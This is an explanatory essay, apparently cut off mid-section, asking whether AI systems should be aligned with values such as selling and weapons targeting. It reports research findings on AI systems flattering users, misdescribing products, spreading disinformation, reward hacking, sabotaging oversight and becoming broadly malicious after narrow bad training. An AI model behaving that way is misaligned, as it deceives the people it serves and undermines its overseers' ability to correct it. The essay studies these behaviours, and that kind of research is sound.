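# Should AI systems be given all human values? The test cases of targeted advertising and weapons targeting

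## What does it mean to give an AI system human values?

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act according to a chosen set of human values. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the one they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes this warning as an early version of the problem that AI researchers now work on.

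Most discussions of giving AI human values focus on agreeable ones, such as honesty, fairness or care for the vulnerable. But people also value selling things to one another and defeating their enemies. A system that acted on everything people value would write advertisements aimed at individuals and help choose whom to bomb. Some regard this as a plain consequence of building AI for people as they are, while others see it as a reason to be more selective about which values an AI is given.

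### How a value gets into a system

Technology carried values long before AI. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of Baron Haussmann's Paris, where wide boulevards made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. AI systems can carry more values than streets or hammers because they respond to their surroundings and select among many possible actions. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an AI system will act fairly or compassionately in situations its designers never saw.

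Encoding a value means making a system act on it. Developers do this through the objective they set, the data they train on, the feedback they collect and the rules they write.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) shows how training an AI system for one objective can change its other behaviour. The researchers trained two small language models (programs that generate text) to win customers. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, twenty simulated shoppers picked the pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained the model further on the winners. One model, Llama, then beat its earlier version in about 56% of contests, and human volunteers favoured its pitches at a similar rate. The share of its pitches that misdescribed the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%, a small change in absolute terms. The other model, Qwen, misdescribed products more often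 under one training method while selling hardly any better, so the link between sales and dishonesty looks weaker than the title suggests. Still, nobody had asked for misdescription, and the researchers saw it even when they told the models to stay truthful.

Training data can shape an AI system's values without stating a goal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI. When they added more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, the models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the scores. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

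OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, provides an example of training on feedback. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT‑4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the failure to several changes in combination and said that the ratings had probably made it worse, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The few users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

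The clearest example of written rules is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and conduct that the company intends for its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. In practice, companies mix the methods. For example, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company starts from written principles and then uses ratings to teach its models how to apply them.

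All four methods leave open which value to encode. The training loop that rewards a persuasive pitch could as easily reward an honest one.

### One request, six targets

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed things a developer might align an AI system with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Later writers, including Großmann (2026) in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, still draw on this list. The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the owner of a small firm that makes air purifiers types "sell more of this product" into an AI system that can write advertisements, set prices and choose who sees them. The owner is the system's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

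If the target is the owner's *instructions*, the system does literally what it is told. It might cut the price below cost, or tell asthmatics that the purifier will cure them, since either would sell more units. Literal obedience has gone wrong in practice. Researchers trained an AI agent to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

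A system that follows *expressed intentions* would aim for what the owner plainly meant, profitable sales to customers who keep the product. It would avoid the ruinous price, and it would avoid the false cure unless the owner intended it. Intentions are therefore an incomplete safeguard, because a person can intend something ignorant or cruel.

*Revealed preferences* are what a person seems to want, judged only by what they choose. Suppose the owner of an online shop put a false "two hours left" clock on the website whenever sales dipped. A system that learned from this record might infer that the owner likes such clocks and produce more of them. That inference could easily be wrong, since many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and the owner may only have copied a rival in a bad month. It is also unclear why past choices should have any authority over what a machine ought to do.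 People choose things that harm them, some want to see others fail, and people who have had few opportunities often learn to want little.

*Informed preferences* are those the owner would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. If the false clock leads to returned goods and bad reviews, an informed owner would drop it. If the trick works and nobody finds out, an owner who cares only about revenue has no reason to stop. David Hume held that reason and full information are compatible with any goal. Philosophers who reject this view have to say which goals reason rules out, and they give different answers.

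The owner's *interests* are what is good for the owner regardless of what the owner wants, such as health, security and friendship. A system that served these interests might advise against an expansion that would end the owner's marriage. If it also served the customers' interests, it might decline to advertise to people whose air is already clean. But having an interest in something does not entitle a person to it. Stealing a competitor's customer list could be in the owner's interest, so a further principle must determine how far one person may gain at another's expense.

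The remaining option is *values*, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as some person or society defines it. It would probably run honest advertisements, avoid preying on the frightened parents of sick children, and otherwise do as the owner asks. Gabriel prefers this target, provided people with different moral outlooks could fairly agree on the principles. It is attractive because it can combine the owner's direction with limits on that direction, but a society that treats hard selling as ordinary commerce will set those limits differently from one that regards it as bullying.

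Under the first four targets, the welfare of the purifier's buyers matters only as far as the owner cares about it. Intent alignment takes the same approach, aiming to make a system try to do what its operator wants, whereas social alignment would have the system take account of everyone it affects. Anyone who thinks the buyers matter in their own right has to choose interests or values as the target, or count other people's preferences as well as the owner's.

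### What people value and what is worth valuing

"Human values" can mean what people in fact value, which a psychologist or market researcher can try to find out, or what is worth valuing, which no survey can settle. The six targets span both senses. The second sense belongs to value theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes as the study of value and goodness in general. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that neither philosophical value nor moral importance is the same as market price. Advertising plainly has market value, but we can infer very little from that about whether it is worth valuing.

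The following argument mixes up the two senses of "human values": AI systems should act on human values; people value defeating their enemies; therefore AI systems should help people defeat their enemies. The first premise sounds obvious because most readers take "human values" to mean things worth valuing. The second is obvious only as a report of what people want. No single meaning makes both premises obvious, so the conclusion still needs an argument. People can also make the reverse mistake. Someone who says that advertising cannot be a human value because it is manipulative has shown, at most, that people value something they should not.

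*Don't use the phrase "human values"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people should drop the expression because it blurs preferences with moral goodness. It also does not specify whether the values are the speaker's, most people's, some people's, or those that people would have after reflection. The phrase tends to assume, without argument, that humans already want the same things or would come to want them with enough time and information. The post proposes that people instead name those whose preferences they mean, or say "moral goodness" if they mean that.

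A commenter under the post defended the vagueness, arguing that newcomers to AI alignment rush to debate which values a machine should have, when the hard and neglected problem is learning how to make a machine pursue any chosen goal at all. A noncommittal word keeps the discussion on that problem. This is a reasonable policy for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a system should aim missiles, because that person has to choose which values the system should have.

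Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, distinguishes human values from goodness and sides mostly with values. A person's values are roughly whatever they feel a pull towards when they imagine it, while "goodness" is the body of messages that people spread about what others should value. Wentworth advises readers to keep the parts of goodness that help them live with other people, and otherwise to attend to what they and others actually value. A commenter raised the case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and whose society taught that this is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, since friends would object, but that in a world where nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals they should, by their own values, do a lot of it. The reply is consistent, but it implies that only the animals in that world would have grounds for complaint,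 and many people will think that is wrong. Another reader described valuing something without feeling a pull towards it. This reader finds shopping for a sick friend merely annoying, yet counts helping sick friends as a considered value.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, observe that technical proposals often take human preferences as the target for alignment. This is practical, because social scientists know how to measure preferences and computer scientists know how to extract them from data. Dale and Saad reply that a target isn't correct just because it is easy to use. Humanity includes sadists and sociopaths, and given its moral record, they think aligning AI with its preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They allow that the right target may depend on the setting. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its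 user, following that user's preferences may do no harm. Advertising and weapons targeting systems don't fit that description, because they are built to affect people other than their users.

### The normative problem

Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying a target into three problems. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will bring about. Großmann's example is an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which looks harmless until a pathogen turns up that relies on a similar one. The dynamic problem is that the target changes. Views about sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, and AI systems may alter the preferences by which people later judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Advertising is a likely place to find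 this shift, since much advertising exists to change what people want.

Solving the epistemic and dynamic problems would not solve the normative one. A developer who knew exactly what every merchant and general wanted, and knew that none of them would ever change their minds, would still have to decide whether to build a system that served those wants. Advertising and weapons targeting raise all three problems in practice, but the dispute over whether an AI system should serve these purposes at all is normative.

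Großmann is pessimistic about settling such disputes. He argues that human values conflict and vary, so they do not define a unique target, and that proposals to choose principles by a fair process only raise the question of what counts as fair. This seems right, but it does not follow that all sets of values are equally good. People who cannot agree on the best set may still agree to rule some out, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

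### The two cases

In targeted advertising, an advertiser uses data about a person, or about what they are doing, to choose which paid messages to show them. For example, someone who has read several articles about marathons sees an advertisement for running shoes. Weapons targeting means selecting people or objects for attack and deciding whether and how to attack them. Commanders did this long before computers existed, and software can now do parts of this work, such as searching surveillance images. The most automated case is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

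Targeted advertising and weapons targeting are both widespread and lawful in many forms. Privacy and consumer law restrict targeted advertising but do not ban it, and the law of war permits attacks on combatants and military objectives under certain conditions. Companies also earn money from both. Advertising pays for much of what people use for free on the internet. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* recounts that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US military before the two fell out over the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use". Both practices also affect people who have not asked for them, unlike translation or help with a tax return, where the result usually affects the person who requested it.

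Targeted advertising and weapons targeting are similar, but they differ in ways that could well justify different answers. A reader can scroll past an advertisement and occasionally gains from it, while a person targeted by a missile has no such choice. However, an army may be using its weapons to protect a population from slaughter, and the sale of an air purifier rarely has such high stakes.

Targeted advertising and weapons targeting may each be a human value, or only a means to things that people value, such as income and safety. If people do value either one in itself, we still have to decide whether an AI system should give that value any weight. The company that builds the system, the customer or government that pays for it, the wider public and the people being targeted all have some claim to make that decision.

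## Are selling and targeting human values, or means to other ends?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want only because it leads to something else. Going to the dentist is instrumental for almost everybody, because they would stop going if they could have healthy teeth without it.

We can try the same test on selling. The owner of the air-purifier firm advertises to bring in money, and would probably stop if the money came in anyway. The money itself is mostly a means to a house or a pension. Likewise, a general who could keep a city safe without firing would hopefully not fire. If selling and targeting are only means to profit, free services, safety or victory, nobody needs to give them to an AI system as values, because a system with the right ends would use them only when they help.

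### What spending shows

The opposing argument is that businesses keep paying for advertising and governments keep paying for weapons, although they could spend the money on something else. On the revealed-preference view, this shows that they value both. The view is attractive because people often misreport what they want. For example, a merchant who calls advertising a necessary evil may enjoy it a good deal.

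However, spending measures value only in the economic sense. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), following the anthropologist David Graeber, describes this as how much people desire a thing, judged by what they will give up to get it. Spending doesn't show whether they want the thing for its own sake. For example, a household that buys three door locks would be glad to live where it needed none.

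Rivalry makes spending an even poorer guide to what people value. Suppose two purifier firms share a market equally. Each spends 10 units on advertising because the other would take its customers if it stopped. Their shares are the same as they would be without advertising, and each firm is 10 units poorer. Their accounts show steady spending on something each would give up if the other did. Neighbouring states can end up in the same position by arming against each other. Not all spending is like this, since people learn from some advertisements about products they didn't know existed, but we can't tell from the accounts alone which kind they record.

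An economist can predict what people will buy without separating means from ends, as long as circumstances stay much the same. But an AI system has to act in new circumstances, including ones where the means no longer serves the end.

AI researchers nonetheless rely heavily on preferences. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024, and judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The exact figures are uncertain. The reviewers found the papers by following citations from four influential ones, three of which mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so a high figure for preferences was likely. They also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, relying on preferences means that a developer can train a model to produce the advertisements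 marketers prefer without anyone having decided that selling is a value.

### Values as criteria for choosing

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, distinguish values from mere means. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend looks for a place that is open and that is intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes about friendship, while being open is just a condition for having dinner.

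They built an interview around this idea, in which a chatbot asks people about a meaningful choice they have made and what they paid attention to while making it. The chatbot sets aside whatever only helped them make the choice. The person sees paying attention to the remaining things as part of living well, and this short list is the value. If someone begins with a slogan such as "Defund the Police", the chatbot asks about a choice of their own, and the answer is usually more personal.

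Suppose the chatbot interviewed a salesperson. The salesperson would discard the question of whether a pitch gets clicks, but might keep the question of whether a purifier suits the size of the customer's bedroom, if they take pride in getting that right. A soldier might discard range and fuel, but keep the protection of people behind the line or loyalty to comrades. For most people, then, selling and targeting would be activities in which they act on their values, rather than values themselves.

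Under this definition, selling and targeting can be values for some people. Some salespeople love the contest and would miss it if they were rich. Some warriors have fought for glory and thought that was the noblest thing a man could do. Taylor thought people use their values to rank options as noble or base, and a conqueror can do that sincerely. So the definition separates ends from means but doesn't settle whether an end is decent, which depends on whether preferences that harm others should count at all. A means can also become an end over a person's life. John Stuart Mill observed that people who first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself, and the same could presumably happen with selling or fighting over a long career.

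Klingefjord and colleagues want AI systems to learn values of this kind because they distrust intent alignment, in which a model does what its operator wants. Such a model can still do harm when operators compete. Political parties may each want only to win votes, but their models may together produce campaigns so persuasive that voters can no longer think clearly. Klingefjord and colleagues expect that in a world of such models, some will wage wars and make addictive products because their operators told them to.

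Klingefjord and colleagues' alternative is least developed for the sharpest conflicts. They tested it with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants judged which values were wiser in which situation, and 89% thought the final arrangement was fair. But the method depends on finding a value that balances the concerns of both sides. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are basically about who wins and who loses, and that the method can't resolve them. For these, they suggest holding a vote or giving different groups their own models, but giving two countries at war a model each would not resolve their conflict.

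### A sale worth losing

The difference between means and ends matters most when they conflict. Suppose a customer is about to buy a purifier that will not work in their damp flat. The sale would earn the firm 20 units and cost the customer 50, counting the price and the furniture that goes mouldy. An honest warning would stop the sale. We can use these invented numbers to compare what a system would do if it valued selling as an end with what it would do if it valued selling only as a means.

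| What the system counts | Stay silent | Warn the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1 | 0 |
| The seller's gain | 20 | 0 |
| The buyer's gain | −50 | 0 |
| Both parties' gains together | −30 | 0 |

A system that counts sales doesn't give the warning, because one sale is more than none, but a system that counts the benefit to both parties does, because 0 is better than −30.

Confusing the means with the end is only part of the problem. The seller's end is profit, and a system that counted profit would also withhold the warning, since a profit of 20 is more than 0. Suppose instead that the customer would return the purifier, and that refunding and restocking it would leave the firm 5 units worse off than if it had never made the sale. The profit-counting system would then warn the customer, but the sales-counting system still would not. Counting profit instead of sales therefore helps the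 buyer only when the buyer's loss also costs the seller money. In the original case, the buyer needs a system that also counts buyers' interests, as social alignment requires.

Adding up benefits can also favor keeping quiet about a customer's loss. If the customer stood to lose only 10 units, silence would produce a total of +10, so the system would not warn the customer. Anyone who thinks sellers owe buyers the truth will want the system to follow a rule of honesty as well as add up benefits.

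A ceasefire raises the same problem in war. Suppose a commander can continue air strikes for a month, hitting 40 targets while return fire kills 30 people in the town the commander is defending. Under a ceasefire, two people in the town would die. The ceasefire is the best option for a system that aims to protect the town, but the worst for a system that aims to hit as many targets as possible, since it would hit none. The enemy might use the pause to rearm and kill more people the following year. A system that aims to protect the town can weigh that danger, whereas one that aims to hit targets would reject the ceasefire even if the peace were certain to last. But a system that aims to protect one town ignores the people on the other side unless it counts them too, just as a system that aims for profit ignores the buyer.

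### Goertzel's argument from upbringing

Developers need something to measure when they train a system, and sales and hits on targets are easy to count, though few firms would say they want sales by any means. A modest worry is that a system trained to raise these counts will learn to do whatever raises them, including lying. A larger worry is that the work will shape the system's whole character, so that it behaves badly in other tasks too.

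The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has the larger worry. He helped establish research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of ability of a human mind. In the 2026 podcast episode *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he and the host, Shapira, discussed how to make AGI benevolent.

Goertzel compares alignment to bringing up children. A child raised like an attack dog may one day turn on the parent, while raising a child to be loving often works, though without any guarantee. He thinks developers should place compassion among an AI's highest goals and then work alongside it on beneficial projects as it matures. He regards it as common sense that a warm system that wants to help everyone is a better bet than an equally clever one built to help a single country dominate the rest, by blowing them up if necessary. He complains that most of the money goes toward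 pursuing profit and national security. By this reasoning, advertising and drone coordination are worse starting points for an AI than medicine or education.

Goertzel cares so much about how an AI starts out because he expects advanced AI to rewrite itself. He says he has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI, built in the right way, will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. He has also tried to show that an AI with a nasty start would become kind, but admits he has not managed to. If compassion tends to last and nobody knows whether a nasty AI would improve, it is sensible to start with a compassionate one.

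But he also admits that his argument works only above a certain level of intelligence. He cannot show that the goals of an early, roughly human-level system would be stable, and he considers the period between that system and superintelligence the most dangerous. His mathematical argument is therefore weakest at the stage when upbringing would have to take effect.

Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from birth. Goertzel agreed that the capacity has to be built in, and said that a loving upbringing brings it out. Engineers would first have to build that capacity into a machine, and they cannot learn how to do so from raising children. The comparison also proves less about occupations than it seems to, since plenty of kind people work in advertising or serve in armies. Goertzel has a stake in the matter too, because he leads organisations that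 build open, decentralised AI in competition with the large companies. None of this refutes his claim about what training does to a machine, which researchers can test.

### Models trained to win

El and Zou's sales experiment, in which training slightly increased misdescription, was one of three. In the other two, they trained the same small models, Llama and Qwen, to win votes with campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and to win attention with social media posts based on news articles. They tried training on the winning messages alone, and also a method called text feedback, in which the model also learned to predict what members of the simulated audience had thought of each message. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the results for falsehoods and other faults.

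The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and fault | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Faulty messages before | Faulty messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misdescription | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales: misdescription | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
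| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Faults rose in five of the six rows. Some were small inventions, such as a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description had not mentioned the material, and a post about a bombing that gave 80 deaths when the article had said at least 78. The most worrying result is in the last row, where disinformation nearly tripled. But competition doesn't always make a model less truthful, since Llama's posts won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation than before.

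The link is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7% of its original level.

El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misdescription in sales rose again, by an average of 18% of its original level, and populist rhetoric in the election task rose by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average. Qwen, which had sold hardly any better with the first audience, gained almost 8 percentage points in sales under text feedback. Its misdescription rose by 6%, well within the variation between runs, so a model can evidently learn to sell more without misdescribing products much more.

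The experiments used small models and simulated customers. Real customers can check a claim or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might discourage fabrication. The automatic checker seems fairly reliable for sales, since human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of 20 pitches. The researchers also noticed an inconsistency in existing safeguards. OpenAI's service rejected their attempt to train one of its models because the job involved elections, but they met no comparable barrier for sales.

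The experiment supports the modest worry that a developer who rewards a count may also get some dishonesty, though often not much. The experiment does not test Goertzel's claim, because El and Zou checked each model only on the kind of work it was trained for. They did not check whether a model trained to sell electronics would also give callous medical advice.

### Does bad work spread?

Researchers have asked a similar question about other kinds of work. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad work makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and looked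 for it in other settings.

The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, education and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, and they trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They gave every copy 44 test prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

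This supports Goertzel's general idea that the work a model learns can affect how it behaves elsewhere, but it does not support ranking occupations. Health and education were among the fields in which bad answers corrupted the model, while good advice about cars did no harm. The effect depended on whether the examples showed the model serving people well or badly. An AI trained on careless medical advice could therefore turn out worse than one trained on honest advertising. Wang and colleagues did not test advertising, but misleading advertisements have a lot in common with subtly wrong advice, and training on thousands of them might well have a similar effect.

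They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Reward hacking, where a model raises its score without properly doing the task, is a closer parallel to counting sales. Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to do this on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. If a sales count had the same effect, the model would deceive its supervisors as well as its customers, but without the general malice that bad advice produced.

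The strongest results came from unusually bad training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the share of incorrect ones. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, so this kind of training is not much like a childhood. However, later training did not remove the effects that Tice and colleagues got from documents about AI. The effects of early training on large amounts of general text may last longer than those of brief later training on bad examples.

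Later studies help to explain the spread. Wang and colleagues had found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one, which they called the "toxic persona", made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text that matched the patterns found stories about villains and domination. Training a model on bad work seems to cue it to act like a character from its earlier training data.

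The model's starting point matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven: the model answered some test questions much worse than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. This fits Shapira's point that the effect of a child's upbringing depends on what was there beforehand.

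Neither El and Zou nor Wang and colleagues trained a model for a military task, and their results are hard to apply to one. A system that correctly identifies a tank gives the right answer, much as a model does when it gives good advice about brakes, but it also helps to kill the crew. If models learn by picking up a character, the effect of training on targeting may depend heavily on whether the examples read like the work of a careful officer or of a villain bent on domination. The idea of character may not apply at all to software that only recognises objects in images. With language models, a researcher could train one copy on lawful targeting decisions, another on unlawful ones and a third on sound medical advice, then ask all three the same unrelated questions.

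## Does alignment favour good aims over bad ones?

The same training method would produce a scrupulous targeting adviser, a murderous one or a doctor if the researcher changed only the training examples. This is why some researchers call alignment *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nuclear physics is a familiar example, since it gave people both power stations and bombs. If alignment is dual-use, improving it will help whoever uses it, including dishonest merchants and brutal commanders.

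### Aligned with whom?

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) compare intent alignment, which they call "direct alignment", with social alignment. A system with intent alignment pursues its operator's goals, while a socially aligned one weighs the interests of everyone it affects.

They illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system succeeds, but it also makes users more politically polarised. In one version, this dismays Mark, who had set too narrow a goal, so the system fails at intent alignment. In the other, Mark finds out and carries on regardless, so the system does what he wants and fails only at social alignment. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions. Checking for intent alignment would therefore show whether the system does what Mark wants, but not whether it is good for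 its users.

Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning an effect on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit's examples include a system that tricks consumers into buying things. Better intent alignment does not reduce such harms and can increase them. If the owner of the air-purifier firm wants to frighten parents into buying, a perfectly aligned system will frighten them more effectively than a poorly aligned one. A commander who wants to shell a crowded market will hit it more reliably with such a system.

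Social alignment doesn't require a system to harm nobody. A firm that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and most societies accept this because buyers benefit. The system has to weigh the gains and losses as society would. Economists model this with a social welfare function, a rule that scores each option by how well off it leaves everyone. Suppose the purifier firm has three options, which produce these invented levels of welfare:

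| Option | Seller | Buyer | Rival | Total | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Honest campaign | 25 | 15 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| Misleading campaign | 35 | 2 | 2 | 39 | 2 |

If the owner cares only about profit, an intent-aligned system runs the misleading campaign, because that gives the seller 35, the most it can get. A system that maximises the total runs the honest campaign. A system that follows the "maximin" rule, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, runs no campaign. Both social rules exclude the misleading campaign, but only maximising the total leads the firm to advertise.

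Korinek and Balwit expect such disagreements. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions and always give society a consistent ranking, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks only the options that people generally agree about. Society might agree that the misleading campaign is worse than the honest one without agreeing on whether the honest one is better than no campaign. A socially aligned system follows the ranking where there is one, and society may let the system's operator decide the remaining cases.

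In war, whether alignment favours good aims over bad ones depends on which society ranks them. A targeting system can serve its own country's aims while doing terrible things to another country. Korinek and Balwit therefore describe a further level of social alignment, for the whole world, which covers only what nearly everyone accepts. They suggest that nearly everyone may agree on keeping humans involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. Most of what happens in a war remains unranked at this level, because the two sides disagree about who should win.

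They also suggest different remedies for the two practices. As an example of a possible ban, they cite the campaign against weapons that kill without human oversight. They suggest a tax or fee on tracking individuals, which much targeted advertising relies on, to reduce tracking without ending it, because it has some benefits.

### The censor's toolkit

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They start from a common definition of alignment as making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. Neither this definition nor the methods require the intentions to be good. Developers teach models to withhold bomb-making instructions, and a government can use the same technique to make a model withhold information about a massacre in its country's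 history.

All alignment suppresses or changes some of what a model would otherwise write, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. A use also counts if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They then match three stages of a model's development to cases of misuse.

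| Stage | Usual purpose | Reported misuse | Effort and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removing unsafe or poor-quality text | Chinese companies remove text that conflicts with "core socialist values" | Very expensive, but changes what the model knows |
| Further training on preferences or written rules | Making the model helpful, honest and harmless | China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party | Moderately expensive and lasting, though later training can undo it |
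| Hidden instructions and filters on the running model | Setting the model's role and blocking harmful answers | Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, whose hidden instructions apparently then changed | Cheap and quick, but superficial |

Censorship also affects some models that the censor doesn't control. Western models avoid some topics when people question them in Simplified Chinese, because they were trained on Chinese text shaped by censorship.

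Ball and Hackemann consider two opposite objections. The first is that they exaggerate the danger. Governments can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies can restrain both governments and companies. They reply that courts can do this only where states are willing and able to enforce the law, and that the US constitution may protect a company that slants its own model. The second objection is that researchers should stop working on alignment. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read, and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) protect that freedom much as software for evading internet censorship does. Ball and Hackemann reject this because models without safeguards can help criminals and have already harmed vulnerable users. They want researchers to continue, but with more openness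 about how companies align their models, more competition between models and better public education.

### From censorship to selling and shooting

The technical part of this argument applies fairly well to advertising and weapons. A company can train a model on the answers that sell most, or add a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand. An army can train a model to help plan attacks it would otherwise refuse to discuss. However, alignment methods contribute less to some weapons than to others. A program that recognises tanks in photographs mainly needs labelled photographs, and nobody has to teach it to be helpful or harmless. The argument applies best to language models that advise commanders or write plans.

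The moral part of the argument is harder to apply to advertising and weapons than to censorship. Political censorship clearly fails Ball and Hackemann's human rights test, but a labelled advertisement for running shoes doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights. An assistant that secretly slants its advice towards a sponsor would fail their other test, since users could not see what was happening. Neither test settles much about weapons. People have a right to life, but the law of war permits attacks on combatants, so one would first have to decide which attacks are lawful and whether the law is right.

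Ball and Hackemann's remedies also suit censorship better than weapons targeting. If one chatbot conceals a massacre, a reader can ask another, but a choice of models does not help people in the path of a missile, because they are not the ones using the models. Competition may even make matters worse. It usually made El and Zou's models less honest, and it can leave neighbouring states worse off when they arm against each other.

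Alignment is also not quite neutral between purposes. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, Dung observes that calling a model aligned is a value judgement, because it means judging the model's behaviour desirable. Dung adds that some ethical views may be easier to train into a model than others. For example, if raters prefer answers that are quick and pleasant to read, the model may learn to give those instead of more helpful answers that take effort to read. Because clicks are easier to record than regret, this could favour advertising that people like at first and regret later.

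Bad aims may also be harder to confine. Wang and colleagues found that training a model on bad advice in one field could make it malicious in others, and Ball and Hackemann report that changes to Grok's instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", led it to praise Hitler. A propagandist who wants a model to lie about one subject may therefore get one that behaves badly on many. But this would be weak protection against misuse, because the propagandist could keep adjusting the model until the side effects disappeared, and a firm that only wanted a pushy sales style might never see any.

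### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply the dual-use worry to a much more powerful technology, AGI. They define AGI as a system that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and they assume that it pursues goals. They argue that AGI would be dangerous whether it was misaligned or aligned.

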